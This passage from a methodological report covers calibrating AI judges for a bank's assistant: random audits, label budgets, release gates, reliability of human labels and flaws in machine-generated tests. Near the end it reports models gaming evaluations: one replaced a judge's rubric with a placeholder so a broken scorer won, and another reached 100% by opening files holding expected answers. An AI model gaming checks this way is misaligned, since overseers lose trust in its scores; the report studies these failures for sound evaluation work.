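If people check only the doubtful cases, they never see the judge's confident mistakes. About 300 of the bank's 5,000 accepted verdicts would be wrong and go unread. The threshold limits the number of these mistakes but not their seriousness. If the judge confidently passes answers that quote last year's fees, a large share of the 300 could concern the same fee.

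Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge does not solve this, and the stronger judge may share the first one's mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and escalates the rest. On prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge it tested was confident but did little better than chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other more than with human labels on all seven of its test sets with graded scores.

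A person therefore has to check some of the verdicts that nobody doubts. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, shows how to do this with moderate effort. Two AI judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, scored the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled those 252, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts.

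The human label matched DeepSeek's verdict on about three-fifths of the disputed responses and on 91.4% of all responses after weighting, so the human disagreed with DeepSeek on roughly 5% to 6% of the responses where the judges agreed. Because the judges agreed on 2,748 responses, even this low rate amounts to about 150 mistakes, compared with about 100 among the disputed responses. If the researcher had labelled only the disputed responses, they would have missed most of DeepSeek's mistakes.

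The labels must be weighted because each labelled response from the agreed group represented about 11 others, while each disputed response represented only itself. A simple average of the 504 labels would have put DeepSeek's agreement with the human at about 77%.

The bank can audit its accepted verdicts the same way, by checking a random sample. If it checks 300 of the 5,000 and finds no serious mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. That could still mean up to 50 serious mistakes in the run, so the bank may prefer to read every answer on the most dangerous topics.

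### Dividing the budget between people and the judge

Reviewing 5,000 declined answers may cost more than the bank can afford. If the bank mainly needs an accurate pass rate, it can label a random sample and use PPI++, the tuned correction. It then has to decide how many answers the judge should score for each one a person labels.

Suppose a human label costs $10, close to what the researchers in Rwanda paid clinicians, and a judge's verdict costs $0.01. If the judge scores N answers and people label m of them, the variance of the corrected pass rate is

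variance = V × [(1 − ρ²) / m + ρ² / N]

V is the variance of the human labels, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. More labels reduce the first term, and more machine verdicts reduce the second. The total cost is m times the price of a label plus N times the price of a verdict. The split is best when an extra dollar would reduce the variance equally either way:

(1 − ρ²) / (m² × label price) = ρ² / (N² × verdict price)

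Rearranging this gives

N / m = √[ρ² / (1 − ρ²) × label price / verdict price]

The bank's ρ² is 0.47 and a label costs 1,000 times as much as a verdict, so the ratio of verdicts to labels is √(0.47 / 0.53 × 1,000), or about 30. With $4,000, the bank would buy about 388 labels and 11,650 verdicts. This gives the precision of roughly 715 human labels, compared with 400 if it spent the whole budget on human labels.

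| Machine verdicts per human label | Human labels | Machine verdicts | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | 396 | 3,960 | 690 |
| 30 | 388 | 11,650 | 715 |
| 100 | 364 | 36,364 | 685 |

The exact ratio of judge-scored to human-labelled answers matters little. If the judge scored the 10,000 answers the bank already has and people labelled 390 of them, the estimate would be just as precise. The quality of the judge matters much more, because it limits how many human labels the judge can save. With the Mayo Clinic judge, whose ρ² is about 0.70, spending the same $4,000 would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,210 human labels, compared with about 430 for the best judge in the study of workers' ratings, whose ρ² is 0.085.

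*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this rule for ordinary PPI, with the judge's average squared error in place of the correlation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and a simple check on the result. The share of the variance due to the limited number of labels should equal the share of the budget spent on them. At the bank, both are 97%. The experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* used fewer labels than its rule recommends.

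The bank cannot know ρ before it has any labels. In some of their tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues labelled the first 200 items, used those labels to estimate the formula's inputs, and then set the rate for the rest. They also included those 200 labels in the final estimate.

The budget should depend on the decision. With $4,000, the margin of error on one pass rate is about 3.2 points, and reducing it to 2 points would cost about $10,000. If the bank splits $4,000 equally between two versions of the assistant and tests them on separate questions, the margin on the difference is about 6.3 points, which is too wide to confirm that one version is 5 points better.

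### Labelling some answers more often

The bank can also make better use of its labels by labelling some kinds of answer more often than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of labelling an answer should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. If the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are wrong four times as often about mortgages as about savings accounts, the bank should therefore label mortgage answers at twice the rate.

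To keep the estimate unbiased, every answer needs some chance of selection, and each correction counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimate = average of [judge's verdict + (human − judge) / chance of selection]

The second part is zero for answers that nobody labels. If the bank labels 20% of doubtful answers and 2% of confident ones, a mistake among the doubtful answers counts 5 times and a mistake among the confident ones counts 50 times. This combines extra checks on doubtful answers with a random audit of the rest, but it can make the estimate unstable because a single confident mistake changes it a lot.

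Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons of two chatbots, using a stronger model in place of human raters. They reached the same precision with about 40% of the budget needed to use the stronger model alone. Much of that saving came from combining the cheap and expensive ratings, and choosing answers by the judge's uncertainty added little on this dataset. Results were similar on a test closer to the bank's, in which people checked whether answers were correct and supported by a document. The judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were too poor, or varied too little, to help much.

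Sampling by topic is simpler and doesn't depend on the judge's confidence. The bank raised the number of questions about closing a dead customer's account to 200, but a random sample of 390 answers would include only about eight on that topic. If the bank instead labels 60 answers on this topic and 330 on other topics, it can measure the judge's error rate on this topic separately. To calculate the overall rate, it then counts each of the 60 as about 3 answers and each of the 330 as about 30.

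Other methods choose the answers whose human labels will best show how reliable the judge is. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) proposes seven such methods. The best improved the precision of a measure of agreement by up to 41% over random sampling. *Metric Match* (2026) uses the scores of several other judges as stand-ins for human labels when deciding which texts people should label. These methods could help the bank choose between judges with fewer human labels. To then correct the pass rate, the bank needs a random sample or a known chance of selection for each answer.

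### Release gates and triggers for more review

Teams with frequent releases need a fixed rule for when a person must step in. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for an internal marketing assistant. Before each release, a program runs a set of test questions and checks five measures. The set grew from 59 to 133 questions during the study.

| Measure | Needed for release |
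|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% |
| Context kept in research conversations | At least 90% |
| Response time for 95% of answers | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers with evidence, where needed | At least 80% |

The program approves the release if all five measures meet their thresholds. It rejects the release if any measure falls far short, such as when fewer than 56% of the answers that need evidence contain it. Releases in between go to the engineers. Over 38 runs, the program rejected two versions, and it would have approved both without the evidence measure. That measure records only whether an answer contains evidence. A person, or a judge with the source, would have to check whether the evidence supports the answer.

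Maiorano also had two people and a model judge assess 60 cases drawn from different groups. The model judge and the gate hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.13. The gate caught slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which aren't visible in the text. The judge caught poor content that the gate missed. A sample of 60 is enough to discover such gaps but too small to measure an error rate well. For example, six mistakes in 60 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 20%.

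A gate should also account for the margin of error. Suppose the bank requires a pass rate of 75%. The judge's raw score of 80% meets that requirement, but the corrected interval of 72.7% to 79.0% extends below it. The bank should hold the release and either label more answers or find out which topics are failing.

The same approach can determine when to increase human review between releases. If the accepted verdicts have a disagreement rate of 6%, a monthly audit of 100 will find about six mistakes, and 12 or more less than 2% of the time. The bank could therefore recalibrate the judge whenever an audit finds at least 12. A sudden change in the acceptance share is another useful trigger because it suggests the answers have changed, and the bank can detect it without new labels.

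*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* uses human feedback to keep adjusting the rule for when a small model passes a question to a larger one or to an expert. The bank could do the same, as long as the feedback covers the random audit as well as the doubtful answers.

### Reducing review in stages

A new system can start with full human review and get less if it performs well. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026) explains in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

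A published schedule makes it harder for a company to reduce review quietly, but the number of patients reviewed needs to match the risk. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a short list of acne treatments, but it would be too high for a drug that could kill someone.

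The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, and all parties must approve any change to the company's plan in writing. The bank could adopt a similar rule for its assistant. It might review every answer about dead customers' accounts at first, then half, then a random tenth, and return to full review whenever it changes the model or the documents.

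## Whether human labels are reliable enough to calibrate against

Every method of correcting a judge treats the human labels as correct. If the labels are wrong, the corrected score is wrong too, and collecting more labels of the same kind only narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is right on average, but their proof assumes that every calibration label is correct.

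Suppose people pass a share s of the answers that are really good and a share f of those that are really bad. If θ is the true share of good answers, the corrected pass rate will settle at

people's pass rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

The earlier equation for a judge's bias also applies to human reviewers. If the bank's reviewers pass every good answer and 15% of the bad ones, the bank's estimated pass rate of 75.9% corresponds to a true rate of 71.6%. That is below the estimate's 95% interval of 72.7% to 79.0%.

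Mistakes in the labels also distort the judge's measured accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against human labels show how often the judge disagrees with the labeller, which may differ from how often it is wrong. Of the 300 answers that people at the bank passed, about 18 would really be bad. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', it caught about 12 of those 18. The bank counted those 12 among the judge's 15 wrong fails, so the judge's true sensitivity is 0.99 instead of the measured 0.95. But if the judge missed the same 18 answers, its true specificity is 0.60 instead of the measured 0.70. The 400 pairs of verdicts are the same in both cases, so a tester can correct for human error only by knowing how often people are wrong and assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

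This objection gets stronger as models improve. When a judge is right and the reviewer is wrong, the correction counts the judge's verdict as an error, so it cannot show that a judge is more accurate than the reviewers.

The objection matters most for questions that have a correct answer, such as what fee the bank charges. If the bank instead wants to know how often its staff would approve of an answer, their approval is what it is measuring. Reviewers can also disagree for different reasons. Suppose two of them disagree about an answer on joint accounts. One may have overlooked a sentence, they may have different opinions about how much advice staff need, or the rubric may require a "complete" answer without explaining what that includes. The bank can often find out which by asking the reviewers to discuss the answer.

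### Mistakes by experts

Experts make mistakes even on questions with a single numerical answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them.

Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the experts' solutions. When the researchers and the experts rechecked the mismatches, they found subtle errors in the experts' work, and Astra was right in all of these cases. With 50 problems, each error would have lowered its score by two percentage points. The researchers graded by comparing numbers, without a model judge.

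*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors from six existing physics tests. Only 19 were real mistakes. In 95 cases the scorer had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different but equivalent form. The other 194 came from faults in the tests, either wrong reference answers or questions that left out necessary information.

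After physicists removed the faulty questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14. Faulty answer keys can therefore hide differences between models as well as lower their scores, although part of the change may come from dropping 86 of the 202 questions.

On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Faults are most likely to turn up in those questions, so these figures do not mean that most reference answers are wrong. A search that starts from rejected answers also cannot find wrong answers that the key accepts.

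Disagreement with a model is still an easy way to decide which labels to check. *Physics* (2025), which introduces a set of university-level problems, looked for cases where two models gave the same answer but the reference answer was different. A check of 122 such problems found 8 suspected errors in the reference answers, and a second person confirmed 6 of them. Most of the disagreements were not caused by label errors, perhaps because both models came from the Qwen family and made the same mistakes, and because the reference answers had already been audited once.

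The bank could similarly recheck the 45 labelled answers on which the judge and the reviewer disagreed. In the example above, this would find 12 of the 18 bad answers that reviewers had passed. But if the bank rechecks only these answers, every correction will move a label towards the judge's verdict. Agreement would rise from 89% to 92%, while the mistakes that the judge and the reviewers share would remain. The bank should therefore also recheck a random sample of the other 355.

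A second reviewer can find mistakes without relying on the judge. If two people each miss 15% of the bad answers independently, they will disagree on 7 or 8 of every 100 answers, and both will miss a bad answer in fewer than 1 of every 100. A third person can settle the disagreements. If the bank labelled 300 answers instead of 400 and used the other 100 labels for second opinions, the margin of error, excluding reviewers' mistakes, would grow only from 3.1 to 3.6 points. Reviewers' mistakes shift the estimate by 4.3 points in this example, so the second opinions are more useful than the extra answers. They help much less if both reviewers learned the rules from the same outdated manual.

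### Real differences of opinion

More careful reading will not settle a real difference of opinion. Suppose 60% of the bank's staff would approve of each of 100 answers. If the bank asks one randomly chosen person about each answer, about 60 answers will pass. If it asks a large panel and takes the majority verdict, all 100 will pass. Both results are correct, but the first measures how often a staff member would approve, and the second measures how many answers most staff would approve of. The bank has to choose which to measure before it calibrates the judge.

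Disagreement among reviewers does not bias the first measure as long as the bank assigns reviewers to answers at random. But if one strict lawyer labels every answer, that lawyer's standard becomes the target.

Disagreement among reviewers also limits how many human labels a judge can save. Suppose everyone approves of 65% of the answers, everyone rejects 15%, and opinion is evenly split on the other 20%. Even a judge that predicted the exact share of staff who would approve of each answer could not predict which reviewer the bank would ask. Its ρ², the squared correlation with the human labels, would be at most 0.73. The sample efficiency factor, which measures how much a judge multiplies the effective number of human labels, could not exceed 3.75.

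One remedy is to keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to a single verdict, and to have the judge predict that spread, as Lail did. When a group is evenly split, the judge can predict the split correctly, but any single verdict would contradict half the group.

Measuring that spread takes many labels. Lail divided the 100 human labels on each sentence pair into two halves of 50, which differed by 0.158 on average, on a scale from 0 for identical splits to 2 for no overlap. The judge's predictions were about three times that far from the human split, so the judge was still making real errors. The bank cannot afford 50 labels per answer, but two labels on each of 100 random answers would let it estimate roughly how common disagreement is.

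### Criteria that change during grading

People may not know their own grading standard until they have read some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls the resulting changes in that standard "criteria drift". The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that proposes automated checks and keeps those that best match a user's grades, and watched nine developers of language-model software use it. Most worked on the supplied task, in which GPT-3.5 picked out the names of up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each tweet.

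Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also twice reported failing an answer that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

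Participants could also use the same words for different rules. They all wanted answers without hashtags, but one thought that "#Nike" should not produce an entry at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second.

The study was small, and most participants were grading an unfamiliar task in a single session. A specialist with an established standard might change it less. But the problem is general, because people need criteria to grade answers but discover what those criteria are through grading.

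A shift in reviewers' criteria can produce a false difference between two versions of a system. If the bank's reviewers label all the old version's answers first and become more lenient as they go, the new version will seem better even if nothing has improved. The bank can avoid this by mixing the two versions' answers and hiding which version produced each one. It should also have reviewers grade a few dozen practice answers and rewrite the rubric before they start on the calibration set. One EvalGen participant suggested looking at a minimum of 20 examples first. The bank can check whether the standard has changed since the start by having reviewers grade some early answers again at the end, without telling them which ones are repeats.

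### Answers that one rater could defend either way

Even a rater who is sure of the criteria may find more than one label reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases. Most rating tasks force the rater to choose one label, which loses information.

If 60 of 100 reviewers pass an answer, it may be that 60 think it can only be a pass and 40 think it can only be a fail. It may also be that all 100 could defend either verdict and 60 happened to choose "pass". Guerdan and colleagues prove that testers cannot use forced choices between pass and fail to tell these cases apart, however many they collect. To fix this, testers can let raters select every label they find reasonable, or add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are defensible.

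Requiring raters to choose one label when several seem reasonable can change which model is selected as a judge, because people and models may make opposite choices in the same unclear case. In tests with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the usual method, which relies on these forced choices, sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 30% worse than the one selected using all the labels raters found reasonable. On a task about toxic comments, forced choices ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second from last, although Mistral Small was the best judge when all reasonable labels were counted.

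The toxicity result, however, depends on what share of the raters who did not call a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. The original raters had to choose one label, so this share had to be assumed in an earlier version of the analysis. Sonnet remained the most consistent with human decisions if the share was 20% or less, but Mistral Small overtook it at 30%.

The same researchers used simulations to compare the effects of forced choices and ordinary rating mistakes. Even when raters made mistakes 30% of the time, the mistakes usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did, because the same wrong labels counted against every judge. However, mistakes had a large effect on the estimated share of toxic answers. When raters had a clear "maybe" option, one label per item was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three labels per item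 under forced choice.

With a "maybe" option, the bank can decide later how to count doubtful answers. It might count them as fails when they concern a dead customer's account and as passes when they concern a branch's opening hours.

### When judges and people disagree about different answers

Unclear categories can also make a judge look as good as a human labeller when it is not. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 models reply when a user disputes their answer. A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 32,340 replies on four dimensions, including whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

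An expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those. The judge and the first expert had a kappa of 0.52 on what had happened to the claim, and the two experts had a kappa of 0.54. By the common standard of human-human agreement, the judge was almost as good as another person.

The two experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those, or 44.9%. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge's match rate rose to 85.2%. On the other three classifications, it matched the experts on 84% to 96% of the replies they agreed about. The judge could usually tell whether a model had kept its claim, but it differed from the experts on when a claim counted as softened rather than kept.

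The two kappas are also hard to compare because the 100 replies were probably harder than the rest of the 320. The judge's agreement with the first expert was 70.9% on all 320 replies, but on those 100 it would have been only 62% even if the judge had matched that expert on all 31 replies that the experts disagreed about.

The judge classified 65% of all replies as maintaining the original claim and 18.4% as modifying it. The combined figure of about 83% is more dependable than either figure alone. If a decision depends on separating maintained claims from modified ones, the remedy is to define the boundary with examples and have people label the replies again.

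The bank can run the same check by comparing its judge with the reviewers only on answers where the reviewers agree. If the judge often disagrees with them on those answers, it's probably not because the answers are hard to grade.

### Reliability and validity

Raters who agree with each other may still be measuring the wrong thing. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another person makes it. Validity is whether the measurement captures what the tester wants to know. Three reviewers could all agree that an answer is clear and thorough without any of them checking whether the fee it quotes is current.

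*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) studied freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 read the facts of 22 cases, wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students then rated 60 of these assessments against the court's reasoning.

The students agreed 97% of the time on whether the model had carried out each of the four steps in the legal test. Their 1-to-5 ratings of how comprehensively it had done so were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But agreement corrected for chance was 0.14 for whether the steps were carried out and 0.09 for comprehensiveness. Raina and colleagues explain that nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce close agreement. This clustering also makes the ratings a weak basis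 for calibration, because they barely separate better assessments from worse ones.

The ratings barely correlated (0.08) with whether the model predicted the outcome correctly. Comprehensiveness ratings averaged 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones. A bank that used thoroughness as a sign of correctness could also rate wrong answers about as highly as correct ones.

With 60 assessments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, so the study rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. The outcomes were also a poor test of reasoning. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model could be right that often by always predicting one, and GPT-5.4 did little or no better. The court also sometimes relied on information the model did not have. The students' ratings may therefore be a valid measure of legal reasoning even though they do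 little to predict the outcome.

Raina and colleagues also had three models judge the assessments. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other more than the students did (0.41 compared with 0.09), but each judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The students' low reliability makes this conclusion less certain. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

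reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is roughly 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of 0.23. The highest correlation to expect with that average is the square root of its reliability, about 0.48, even for a judge that measured reasoning quality perfectly. The best judge's correlation of 0.33 should therefore be compared with 0.48 rather than 1. To find out whether the judges or the students caused the low correlation, the researchers would need more raters, or assessments that varied more in quality.

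To check whether the labels are valid, the bank needs to compare them with independent evidence. Adding raters cannot establish validity, because they may all be judging the wrong quality. The bank could look up 50 fees in the system that charges customers, or record how often a branch has to undo something it did on the assistant's advice. If answers that reviewers passed lead to as many corrections as similar answers they failed, matching the judge more closely to the reviewers will not make the assistant safer to use.

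## Whether machine-made tests need human review

Even with reliable labels and a well-calibrated judge, the bank can get a misleading result if its test questions are bad. A program wrote all 10,000 questions, and if nobody has read any of them, the set could contain several kinds of unnoticed fault.

| Fault | Example at the bank | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected answer | The program misread a fee schedule and expects £35 instead of £25 | Correct answers fail |
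| Unrealistic situation | The question cites a clause number, but staff would type "customer died, what do I need?" | The score says little about performance at work |
| Duplicated or missing cases | Forty questions ask about one fee and none about joint accounts | One mistake counts 40 times and another not at all |
| Wrong target | The question gives away the answer | The assistant passes without finding the right document |

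Calibrating the judge fixes only some of these problems. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is 75% but 4% of the expected answers are wrong. A judge that relies on them will report about 72%, even if it makes no other mistakes. The correction will restore the missing 3 points if reviewers look up each fee and pass the correct answers that the judge failed, but not if they rely on the same expected answers. More labels cannot make up for unrealistic or missing questions, because reviewers label only answers to questions in the test.

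Duplicates also make the margin of error look too small. If the 10,000 questions cover only 500 facts, and the assistant gets the questions about each fact either all right or all wrong, the margin is 3.8 points instead of less than 1.

### From templates to model-written tests

People used to decide the content of every test, even when software produced the sentences. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool whose user lists the abilities a model should have, such as understanding negation, and writes sentence templates for each. A language model suggests words for the gaps, the user chooses which to keep, and the software produces the sentences. The user also sets the expected result for a whole template, for example that changing a name in a film review should not change whether a model calls the review positive. In a user study, practitioners with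 CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

AdaTest, from *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), uses a language model to write more of the tests. The model proposes tests similar to ones that have already exposed failures. A person accepts, rejects or corrects the most promising ones and sorts them into topics, and the model uses these choices in its next proposals. Users found bugs five to ten times as effectively with AdaTest as with earlier methods.

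In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) then did without a person writing or checking most individual questions. They wrote instructions, one model generated questions, and another filtered them. This produced 154 datasets on subjects such as political views and the desire to avoid being shut down. Crowd workers then checked samples and agreed with 90% to 100% of the expected answers, depending on the dataset. At 95% agreement, 500 of the bank's 10,000 answers would be disputed.

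Current test generators usually add automatic checks. HCAT, for instance, keeps the questions that score well for relevance, but a relevant question can still have the wrong expected answer.

### A judge at every stage

*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses a more thorough design. It tests whether AI research agents can find documents that improve a forecast. A task might show weekly unemployment claims and require the agent to find reports that explain how claims will change. The benchmark also deliberately includes misleading documents, such as a report that describes the right cause in the wrong years.

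The program starts with a series of numbers and some background text. It replaces real names with invented ones, splits the background into pieces of evidence, links these into a chain of reasoning, and spreads them over several documents. It then writes 25 misleading documents for each task. A model judge checks the output of each stage. If the output fails, the program retries up to five times before passing the problem to a person.

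The researchers first compared these judges with people. Seven reviewers checked the main stages of 12 trial tasks and marked each output as acceptable or not, producing 117 records. The researchers then rewrote each judge's instructions until the judge was at least as strict as the majority of reviewers, so that any disagreement would come from the judge rejecting an output the majority had accepted. They threw away the trial tasks and regenerated the benchmark from scratch.

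Strictness makes sense here because a good question that is rejected only has to be replaced, while a faulty one that is accepted stays in the test. Suppose 10% of the bank's generated questions are faulty, and a strict judge rejects 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the good ones. The program would have to generate about 13,500 questions to get 10,000 accepted, and about 270 of the accepted questions would be faulty. With a more lenient judge that rejects 60% of the faulty questions and 5% of the good ones, about 450 of the 10,000 would be faulty.

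More attempts would not reduce the 270, because the judge would keep missing the same kinds of fault. A strict judge can also make a test too easy if the good questions it rejects are mostly the difficult ones. The bank could check for this by having someone read a sample of the rejected questions.

A later check of Dr-CiK shows that strict judges still miss problems. A model tried to fill in 908 missing facts using only the finished documents, which the judges had already approved. It got 139 (15%) partly or completely wrong, and the researchers had to edit 148 documents. The 12 trial tasks are also weak evidence of how strict the judges would be on new tasks, because the researchers had adjusted the judges to meet the standard on those 12.

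Tang and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark measured the right skill. On 15 tasks, a simple search program found 87% of the useful documents in the original background texts, because it could match them by name, but only 7% in the generated collection. A benchmark using the original texts would therefore have tested name-matching more than research.

People were still important for making the tasks realistic. Domain experts used real data to write the background for 80 of the 279 tasks, because existing material was often synthetic or lacked the detail a practitioner would include.

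### Programs that search for failures

Some generators keep rewriting a question until the model under test fails. This finds weaknesses quickly but also favours faulty questions, because a question with no correct answer easily produces a failure.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, studied a system that uses models to write hallucination tests. They began with 500 prompts, each with a source text. One model rewrote each prompt, a second answered it, and a judge scored the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it misread the source or went beyond it. The first model then used the score and the judge's explanation to rewrite the prompt again. The system kept the version of each prompt whose answer scored highest.

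In the main experiment, which produced 1,000 prompts, the average score rose from about 27 to 80. A human expert rescored 50 answers and was within 10 points of the judge on 45 of them.

The prompts themselves did less well. In a random sample of 50, an expert found that the source contained the answer for 43, but only 35 of those also asked for nothing beyond the source. The other 15 prompts in the sample had at least one of these faults. One asked what to do with the oil and butter in a recipe that did not specify which kinds to use. Because the sample was small, the overall share of faulty prompts could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

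The system also often shortened the source or removed the instruction to admit when information was missing, so answers that went beyond the source partly reflected what the prompt requested. But bad prompts did not cause all the failures. Of 219 prompts that passed stricter, model-assisted checks, 89 had produced answers with unsupported claims.

The models in this experiment were small or old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The selection problem would remain with better models, because any search for high failure scores will also find questions that raise the score unfairly. If the bank used this method to find weaknesses in its assistant, someone should read every question before the bank counts it as a failure. The bank should also leave these questions out of the assistant's pass rate, since the program chose them for making the assistant fail.

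### Simulated conversations about suicide risk

A test's scoring can be excellent while its situations still need work. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. Language models play the users, and a judge scores the conversations. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the judge with clinicians and asked the clinicians whether the simulated users were realistic.

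The researchers generated 90 conversations by having three models each play ten fictional users with three different chatbots. Six licensed clinicians (two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists) rated the conversations, three per conversation, without knowing which chatbot each came from. They rated whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. The judge used the same rubric.

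The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority rating. The higher figure does not necessarily mean the judge was better than a clinician, because a majority rating is more stable than one person's. With the judge added as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

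The judges were less reliable on the most serious failures. A majority of the clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as potentially very harmful in 106 cases, and the four judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of these. The clinicians also sometimes disagreed with each other, and in more than a quarter of those disagreements, one rated the behaviour as best practice and another as potentially very harmful.

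For realism, the clinicians gave the users a median score of 4 out of 5 on overall presentation but only 3 on how they communicated. Some clinicians noticed that the users repeated themselves, and the developers have since changed the simulation to reduce this.

The clinicians' ratings of a user's suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user talked about that risk matched only 36.5% of the time, close to chance if the three levels were equally common. A chatbot is most likely to miss risk in someone who only hints at it, so when a user meant to be guarded speaks openly, the test is easier than the developers intended, even if the judge scores the conversation perfectly.

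All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, so people trained elsewhere may agree less. The researchers excluded one clinician's realism ratings because that person had helped write the fictional users. All ten fictional users were adults. Bentley and colleagues had no real conversations for comparison, but plan to use them in future.

The bank could check realism more easily by mixing 50 generated questions with 50 that staff have asked and seeing whether branch employees can tell them apart. If they can, their reasons will show what to change.

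### Executable checks

Some testers try to avoid these problems by checking the result with code, so nobody has to judge the answer. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that such fixed checks should override a judge's scores whenever a system uses those scores to improve itself.

Wahi ran systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the version with the best score. In one case, the second model was a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The first model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped returning ratings and the scoring program recorded each missing rating as a 3. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version.

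Wahi lets a model advise on each change, but fixed rules can reject the change. One rule rejects any change that breaks the required output format, and another reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these rules stopped 13 changes. A model had approved six of them before they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The same field report also shows why fixed checks need human review. One was the rule that recorded a 3 for every missing rating. Another required a quotation to share at least half its words with a reference passage, so it failed correct answers that quoted only the important sentence. A third marked contract clauses as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the data. Because of that mistake, the system deleted correct tax instructions from the model it was meant to improve.

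Fixed checks can also reward cheating. A model scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases by opening files that contained the expected answers, but 68.1% without access to those files. Wahi noticed because the expected answer to one case accidentally labelled a full stop a serious violation, which made the case impossible to pass honestly. Wahi now recommends adding such cases on purpose. The bank could include a question whose expected answer is a fee that appears in none of its documents. If the assistant gives that fee, it has probably seen the answers.

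These are one engineer's observations, from test sets of 9 to 100 cases and a single family of models. They show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Correct code that failed its tests

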